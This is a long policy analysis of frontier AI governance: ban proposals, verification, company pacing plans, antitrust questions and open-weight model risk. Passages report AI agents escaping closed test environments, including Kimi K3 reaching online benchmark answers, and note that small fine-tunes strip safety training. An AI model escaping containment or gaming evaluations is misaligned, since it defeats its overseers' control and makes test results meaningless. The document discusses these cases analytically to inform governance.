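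Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would do three main things:

- permanently ban superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules
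- direct that department to work with the State Department on international agreements for a ban.

After the pause, the bill would require companies to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment. Penalties could reach 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

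*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people in this debate would use the term AGI for a system that only matches humans. The permanent ban would therefore cover systems much less capable than those the bill's supporters describe as most frightening.

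The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, one of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors' press release described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". Read literally, the bill would make it illegal to develop, fund or possess models that companies already use. People who want to stop AI development now may see that as a strength, but it is hard to reconcile with what Casar says in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs.

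In November, Casar proposed a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thought it might win some Republican votes. A narrower bill would still need a workable definition of recursive self-improvement, which the first bill never defines.

### Why a ban still centralises power

A ban would leave no frontier developers, but it would not spread power evenly. Some authority would have to set the limit, inspect data centres, judge borderline cases and punish violators. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, one new department would have a say over every advanced AI project in the country. An international ban would also give great influence to the countries that make the chips, because they could stop supplying anyone they accused of violating it.

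The authority would probably need more power over time. As researchers find more efficient methods, a given capability takes less compute, so a fixed limit becomes less effective. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halved each year, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall about a thousandfold in ten years to have the same effect. Inspectors who began with a few very large data centres would end up checking far smaller ones. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls to protect privacy, but that exemption would become harder to keep.

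Enforcing a ban would still concentrate power less than an AGI monopoly would. An inspectorate could abuse its access to trade secrets or favour one country's firms, but it would not own a superintelligence that it could use to overthrow a government. In the worst case, an enforcing country would secretly resume development after everyone else had stopped.

### Can anyone verify an agreement?

AI inspectors would have an easier starting point than nuclear inspectors. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each kind of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He proposes a registry of advanced chips, a record of who is responsible for each one, and random audits.

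Chips could also help inspectors verify their location. An inspector would send a coded challenge and measure how long the chip takes to answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the inspector. Smugglers could make a chip look further away by delaying its answer, but not closer. Other proposed features would stop chips from being joined into large clusters, or require several countries to approve a training run before the chips would start it.

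These methods are much better at finding chips than ideas, since counting chips would not reveal a small team looking for a more efficient algorithm. Training spread over many small sites would also be harder to find. Many of the hardware features still need development, and chips sold without them could stay in use for years. Verification therefore seems most promising for a near-term limit on very large training runs, and least promising for a permanent ban on the knowledge of how to build superintelligence.

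### Distrust between the great powers

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Roll Call quotes him as saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A government with that view has little reason to share the technology or give it up. China has reason to distrust the proposals too, because Forethought invites it to buy into a project in which the United States holds 52 per cent, and Belfield would exclude it altogether. Chinese developers are only months behind the frontier, so Beijing might well prefer to keep competing. A rival that feared exclusion might also resort to sabotage.

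A ban requires less trust than a joint laboratory in one respect, because partners in a laboratory have to share dangerous knowledge, while parties to a ban only have to let inspectors confirm that they have stopped. Sanders wants Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate such a ban, and Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also wants an enforceable deal between the two leaders, but he did not endorse the Sanders-Casar bill and asked for a more measured approach.

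### The record of past international bodies

Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Montreal Protocol, under which every country agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The protocol succeeded, but industry had substitutes for those chemicals, and no country expected to gain military supremacy by cheating. Nuclear technology is a closer parallel to AI, and its history is less encouraging. President Eisenhower proposed an international body that would hold nuclear material itself. Governments eventually created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which mainly promotes and inspects nuclear activity in countries that keep their own material.

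Allies have reason to be wary of American promises too. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb. The F-35 programme has kept its partners together, but it is notorious for delays and cost overruns. These cases favour Forethought's physical safeguards over Belfield's reliance on consultation, because an ally with part of the key need not depend on American goodwill.

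### Would an international monopoly be legitimate?

The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal have about 9 per cent of the world's population. Forethought concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most people but defends it as perhaps the only one the United States would accept. The equity reserved for countries in good standing does little to correct the imbalance. If every country qualified, India would receive about 1 per cent of the total equity and the United States 52 per cent, although the United States has about a quarter as many people.

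A global project would be more representative, but Forethought expects it would require concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the UN Security Council. MAGIC's open membership looks fairer, but without a voting rule it is unclear whether small countries would have any influence.

A ban has the advantage of treating countries more equally than a project that only some of them own. Even so, countries that hoped to use advanced AI to escape poverty would bear part of the burden, and countries with the best models when the ban began would keep their lead.

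## The case for a few companies under public regulation

The leading companies want to keep competing to build frontier AI, under rules that bind all of them. Their leaders reject both a government monopoly and a halt to development. Between June and November 2026 their proposals moved from safety tests before release to limits on how fast AI improves.

### Amodei's proposals

In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. By June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft.

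Under Amodei's plan, any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would undergo tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests or authorise and inspect private testers. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism, because he doubts that AI can safely be left entirely to governments or entirely to companies.

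He also warns against long lists of fixed requirements. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he writes that minor rules can easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while the list omits some of the biggest risks.

The June plan dealt with the models companies release. In September Amodei turned to the speed of development and proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on making AI behave as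 intended.

Pacing differs from a pause because development continues at a speed that someone chooses. The difficulty, according to Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is that nobody knows what this would mean in practice. Amodei's November essay gives part of an answer, in the form of five elements for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
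- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve later models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
- The government could block the training or deployment of models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

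The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which runs without any human involvement. Amodei would not ban AI from all research, since companies have used it for years to write routine code. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.

These rules would govern what companies do internally, whereas the June plan mostly applied when they released a model. States could pass stricter laws, and obeying the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused, according to passages that *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports.

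### OpenAI's proposals

In June OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law, in which it argued that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the blueprint's method as "reverse federalism", because the federal law would adopt rules that states had already passed or were considering. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* added proposals for common measurements, shared incident reporting and international standards, with the United States in the lead.

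In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for all frontier labs. One would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The other would require a lab to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

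OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the actual i-th token, its perplexity over N tokens is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A score of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

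Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to dispute if every lab uses the same text. It is much less useful for comparing AI with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were already worse at next-token prediction than small models of the time, which were not superintelligent. A lab can also make a model more dangerous through better tools or further training without improving its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity would therefore need other tests to show what a given score means.

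Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, concluded that OpenAI's principles amount to no limits at all. That is a fair judgement of the text as written, but a regulator could turn the principles into real limits by adding numbers and penalties.

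| Proposal | Who would have to comply | Who would enforce it | Likely effect on the number of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Developers of models above a compute threshold | A government agency or testers it inspects | No cap, but newcomers would have to pay for testing |
| Amodei, September | Frontier companies, starting in democracies | Evaluators first, governments later | No cap; rivals would slow down together |
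| Amodei, November | All frontier companies under US law | A federal agency and licensed testers | No cap; followers might gain on a leader that has to wait |
| OpenAI, November | Every frontier lab | Not specified | No cap; followers could catch up with leaders at a threshold |

None of these rules would set the number of developers, but they would affect it in opposite ways. Testing and security cost money, which favours large companies. The aviation comparison is a little awkward here because Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, although certification is only one reason for that. Speed limits would hold back the leader first, while a company some months behind could keep improving until it reached the same limit. They might therefore preserve competition, but more companies would then hold models at the most dangerous permitted level.

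### Competition under common rules

The companies' position relies on both competition and regulation, for different reasons. Competition is supposed to disperse power, because customers can leave a developer they distrust and no single board decides how everyone's AI behaves. OpenAI argues that broadly distributed power is also safer, since more people can help build defences. Regulation is supposed to let a company slow down without falling behind its competitors, by imposing the same delay on all of them.

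The rule has to be costly to break. Suppose a company could gain an extra month's revenue by skipping a safety check. At Anthropic's annual rate of $30 billion in early 2026, that would be $2.5 billion. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion to outweigh the gain. The power to block a model works better than a fine because it removes the gain, which is a good reason to prefer Amodei's November outline to a system of reports and modest penalties.

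Amodei thinks competition can improve safety even without a law, through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

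Mowshowitz accepts that the recruitment effect is real but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. In his view, Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, and the safety practices gained in exchange will not be enough. Amodei concedes that a company can also raise others' standards from second place, which strengthens this objection by weakening the case for staying in front.

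Having three to five companies would also disperse power only to a limited extent. They would still check each other in some ways, for example by offering customers different models, but effective pacing would require them to coordinate their most important decisions. The agency that sets the pace would then make the final decision. This arrangement is close to the mixed form of centralisation that Forethought suggests.

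### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more private companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors around the world, while the host government regulates safety and respects the shareholders' property rights. He compares this model with projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat. The proposal's main advantage is that it stays close to existing arrangements, so governments would not have to create a new institution if AGI were only a few years away.

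Foreign shareholders would profit if the company succeeded, which would give their governments less reason to sabotage it or start a rival. This approach also spreads the financial benefits more widely than a national project would, and it allows several developers to compete.

However, shares go to people who can afford them. If OpenAI were divided equally among everyone alive, each person's share would cost just over $100 at the valuation implied by July's discussion of a 5 per cent government stake. Many of the world's poorest people could not spare that, while a large investment fund could buy billions of dollars' worth. States could buy shares for their citizens, but poor states have less to invest.

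Owning shares would not give people much control either. Thousands of small foreign shareholders could hardly stop a dangerous training run, and the host government could still restrict, tax or seize the company. Bostrom's model is therefore more a way to share the gains from AGI than to decide who may build it, and it would need safety rules like Amodei's as well.

### What voluntary restraint has achieved

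Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay, which Anthropic may extend. The company is also moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it moved earlier. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause limits public access but does not by itself slow development.

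Whenever Anthropic trains a model more capable than existing ones, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on its successors. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. Altman and Brockman say the pause set OpenAI back against its competitors.

Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate what such measures achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

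| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

The first figure is so low because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that delay. The results for the legal wait are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

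Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He measures the delay against his rivals' progress, while Lifland measures it by how much later danger arrives, so both can be right. A company can lose a noticeable part of its lead while delaying danger by only a few days. But continued research also reduces Anthropic's sacrifice, since the company will probably start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

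In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six waits would delay progress by at most 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because Anthropic could keep using its previous model for research.

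Even the legal wait would be much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The power to block models might add the remaining time, depending on where the government set the thresholds. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. He also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement because the American lead over China is shorter than that.

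### Why should company heads set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he believes Amodei is sincere. But he objects to letting the head of a leading company design the rules for his own industry while that company prepares to sell shares to the public. He thinks Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way.

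Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei compares evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy penalties. Anthropic grants access voluntarily and could withdraw it. Pay is also a problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects evaluators earning a fifth of that to eventually apply to the company they are checking. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

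This is a serious criticism of the September plan's first step, which Anthropic adopted on its own. It applies less well to Amodei's wider position, because he had asked in June for the government to have the power to block models, and in November he asked Congress to make evaluators compulsory. A law could also address how evaluators are funded. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, pays its examiners from fees it charges banks, so the banks pay for inspections without choosing or employing the inspectors.

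Karpf's question still matters even if Congress passes such a law, because somebody has to choose the thresholds, and the companies know far more about their models than any agency does. An agency that relied on their expertise could end up adopting their preferred pace. Karpf notes that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wants the commission to use its existing powers more aggressively, which would not require the industry to write new rules.

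### Would an agreement to slow down be a cartel?

Rivals who agree to produce less usually break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, forbids every "conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Lawfare, a legal publication, explains that courts treat openly anticompetitive agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

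An agreement between companies to delay new models is hard to classify because it restricts what they offer, as a cartel would, but its purpose may be to prevent a disaster. That purpose might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and held that such an argument should be made to Congress.

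In outline, the law treats the main possibilities as follows:

- **A company slows down by itself.** This is legal, and covers Anthropic's six-week delay if the company decided on it independently.
- **Companies jointly ask Congress for limits.** The law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition.
- **Companies share safety research or reports of attacks.** This is usually defensible if they keep prices and product plans out of it. Several already cooperate through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.
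- **Companies agree among themselves to delay models.** This carries the greatest risk, and no court has settled it.
- **Companies obey a limit that a federal law imposes.** They are following the law, so they need no agreement with each other.

Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A court might see this statement as a responsible public policy or as an invitation to collude.

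On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of making an illegal agreement six days earlier, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down alone. Their complaint cites Amodei's statement that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They still have to prove that an agreement existed, and public support for a similar idea may not be enough.

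Official reassurance is difficult to get. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024, and the legal publication Just Security points out that individual rulings often take months. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked in response for a safe harbour, a clear exemption for defined kinds of safety and security work.

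AI companies have sought a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from the other side of politics, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

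The cartel objection is strongest against private agreements, which would let a few companies set the pace of development and keep their reasons secret. It is much weaker against a published limit that Congress authorises and courts can review. Such a limit could still protect the leading companies if it held every company at its current level, because no rival could catch up. A limit on absolute capability would be fairer to challengers, who could keep improving until they matched the leaders.

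## The case for many developers and open models

Amodei's rules would leave frontier AI with the few companies that can afford to build it, overseen by a federal agency. Some critics object mainly to the agency, and others mainly to so few companies controlling the technology. These critics come from different political traditions and disagree about regulation and how dangerous AI is likely to become.

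### Free markets

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to government control. He describes markets as "a discovery process" in which companies try different designs and uses of AI and customers choose among them, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. He argues that a government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He has the same objection to small equity stakes and profit-sharing deals as to outright ownership. He would rather rely on broad taxes and on regulations that apply to every industry.

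The argument works best where a bad product harms the customers who chose it. It is weaker for harm to outsiders, since a hospital has no say in which AI hackers use to attack it. It also supports competition in general, and gives companies no particular reason to publish their models' weights.

### Open science

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons. He still thinks it is a mistake to let a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could secretly make a model's answers worse when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision was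 its to make.

He argues that safety comes from error correction. Medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and a closed laboratory has fewer people who can do so. He proposes a research commons, an institution that would give independent scientists frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. He admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes having less money would push its researchers towards ideas the companies overlook.

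Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) similarly argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories included academics, activists, and executives from Meta and Mistral, which released open models and so had a commercial interest in the outcome.

Access to weights helps outside researchers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat. Filters on closed models can also block the behaviour a researcher wants to study. But researchers who want to know where a model's biases come from need its training data, which most open-weight developers do not publish. Most open-weight models therefore allow only part of the scrutiny that open-science advocates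 want.

### Spreading defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up the development of technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Widespread air filtering already slows the virus's spread, pocket air testers warn people of it, and open instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. The outbreak ends within two months because enough people wear masks when their tester detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive.

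Buterin applies the same approach to AI. If an AI tried to take over the world, it would probably have to hack computers, release a disease or manipulate people, so better defences against each would help no matter who had built the AI. He suggests that if an AI hijacks a computer, the computer's owner should be legally liable for the resulting damage, which would give companies everywhere a reason to secure their systems.

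He criticises people who want to decentralise AI but give little attention to defence. If attacking is easier than defending, he expects either a catastrophe or a ruler who offers protection and never gives up power. Open models fit his plan only while they help defenders more than attackers.

### Resilience instead of restricted access

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is above zero. They worry more about people who use AI to commit crimes, undermine democracy or exploit workers. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also want governments to reject nonproliferation, meaning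 policies meant to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) objects to nonproliferation mainly because it depends on a single barrier. The paper argues that one breakthrough in cheaper training could break that barrier, and that a society without other defences would then suffer more. When worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could take down major websites. Better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws provided lasting protection, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA regardless of where the attacker got the instructions.

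Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. That is true of copying a finished model but overstated for training a frontier one, which needs large clusters of chips that are easy to detect. They also concede that the US government has been poor at the ordinary lawmaking, funding and coordination that resilience requires. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain badly defended, and open models may reach attackers faster than those defences can improve.

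They are more cautious about openness than about any other part of their plan. They expect early-warning systems and support for defenders to help however AI develops. But open releases and competition could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing both carefully and being ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system which ignored rules to reach a goal would fail early tests, and its developer would redesign it before trusting it with anything important. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A test did reveal the problem, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But K3 is an open-weight model, so Moonshot can fix its successors but not every copy already in use.

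### Corporate power and public alternatives

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, attributes the industry's preference for ever larger models to Big Tech's interests. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay critical of this view, groups AI Now with other organisations that want to shift authority from companies and regulators to the communities AI affects. Activists in this tradition often favour small models for particular tasks, run on community-owned infrastructure. They would ban some systems, most often facial recognition and autonomous weapons.

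Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* calls for policies against monopolies, fair access to AI resources and enforceable rules instead of self-regulation. These critics share Thierer's suspicion of concentrated power but want much more government action than he does. Some also suspect that the leading companies' safety warnings protect their market position.

Open models can give users bargaining power. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer raises prices, changes the model's behaviour or withdraws it. The company can also change what the model refuses to do. Even customers who prefer a closed model benefit, because they can credibly threaten to switch to an open one.

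Hardware limits how far open models can decentralise AI. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1.5 terabytes at half a byte each. A user would need around nineteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the model. Most users would have to rent those chips, although they could choose between hosts. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to increase competition among the companies that build products on them, but not among the few that supply chips and computing power. Regulators would have to deal with those suppliers separately, through antitrust action.

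Cosmos Institute raises practical objections to community ownership. Somebody has to decide who belongs to the community, pay for the computers and settle disputes over data. If all models were small, the public might also miss out on benefits such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A publicly funded research commons like Konwinski's would avoid some of these problems because it could still work on large models.

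### Many AI systems checking one another

If many AI systems have roughly equal power and one goes wrong, the others might be able to contain it. Beren, an AI researcher who blogs under that name, compares this with the way a mostly cooperative society contains its criminals. Having many systems also gives people several chances to get alignment right. If one AI controlled everything, a mistake in its goals could be permanent, whereas a flawed system among many would soon face better ones.

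The argument that rival AI systems can contain one another depends on none of them getting too far ahead. If capability doubles every *d* days during a period of rapid self-improvement, and the leader starts *L* days before its nearest rival, the leader will be 2^(L/d) times as capable. With a 91-day lead, it would be twice as capable if capability doubled every 91 days. If capability doubled every week, it would be about 8,000 times as capable, and its rivals could hardly contain it. Beren is inclined to doubt such fast doubling because training a new model takes months, but he is very unsure. The leader may also have unreleased models, which would make its real lead longer than it looks.

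Competition could also make even a well-aligned population of AIs less aligned over time, because an AI that spends resources helping people may be outcompeted by one that spends everything on copying itself. AIs that check one another also need to fail in different ways. If most of them descend from the same few open models, they may share a weakness, and an AI with that weakness would be poor at evaluating the others.

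### Released weights cannot be recalled

A closed developer that discovers criminals using its model can block their accounts, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. None of this works once people have downloaded the weights of an open model. Its developer cannot see what they do with it or make them install a safer version.

The safeguards inside the model offer little protection either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Researchers have also tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, but others broke the best of these methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Only one skilled team needs to do this, because it can publish the altered model for everyone else. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with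 Z.AI, which develops the open model GLM.

The risk of an attack then rises with the number of users. Suppose one downloader in a million would use a model for a serious attack. If a million people download it and act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. With ten million downloads, an attack is almost certain. Well-intentioned people offset this risk only if they can stop the attack or limit the damage.

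If attack is easier than defence, defenders may be unable to stop people who misuse open models. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in a network, while its owner has to deal with all of them. An engineered disease could be worse, because a small group might create it while the rest of the world needed months to make and distribute a vaccine. One bad user could then cause a catastrophe, however much good the model did for millions of others. The damage could also lead frightened governments to impose the central control that advocates of openness want to avoid.

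Supporters of open models reply that closed models also carry risks, because users can sometimes get round their safeguards and thieves may steal the weights. Defenders also have an advantage in software, because they have better access to their own systems and can use AI to repair flaws before criminals find them. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models require a lot of hardware and expertise to run or modify, so only well-resourced attackers can make full use of them.

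These replies are much stronger for software, which people can repair quickly, than for biology. The protection that hardware costs provide is also temporary. Buterin expects that anything possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in about five years, and the weights will still be available then.

### The marginal risk test

The release of an open model cannot be undone, but the danger it adds depends on what people can already do without it. If criminals can already do the same thing with a search engine or another model, one more open model may change very little. This increase in risk over what people can already use is called marginal risk, and by January 2025 experts broadly agreed that it was the right way to judge open models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

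Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

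They found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had not fully assessed the marginal risk. In their own examples, they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because hackers already had good tools and there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people without technical skill make such pictures on a phone or laptop, and no developer could stop them.

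The verdict on hacking is from early 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best of them finished in seven of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

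The closed models were much better hackers than K3, but the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. K3's safeguards were on and did not prevent it from attacking. The results therefore don't show that K3 added little risk. To find the marginal risk, the testers would have to compare K3 with what a criminal could persuade a closed model to do while its safeguards were working.

The test's baseline also moves, because each new open model becomes part of what people can already use. A series of releases can therefore add up to a large increase in risk even if each one looks minor. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot anticipate unknown risks or weigh a model's benefits against its dangers. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still described how much risk open models add as unclear.

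### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Moonshot tried to reduce the danger before publishing its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, and compared the result with a version trained without the removal. Constantin gives the scores on Moonshot's own test, which measures how often a model can exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
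|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Without the removal, its score would have been 57.2 percentage points higher than K3's. Moonshot gave up 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth.

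Filtering probably had a small effect because hacking relies on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of AI coding agents. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, which depend more on specialised knowledge.

Filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data has one major advantage over safeguards that developers add later. Tse and colleagues report that models pretrained without this material are much harder to retrain for harmful purposes. But a user can still give such a model dangerous documents as input, and researchers do not know exactly which training material produces which skills.

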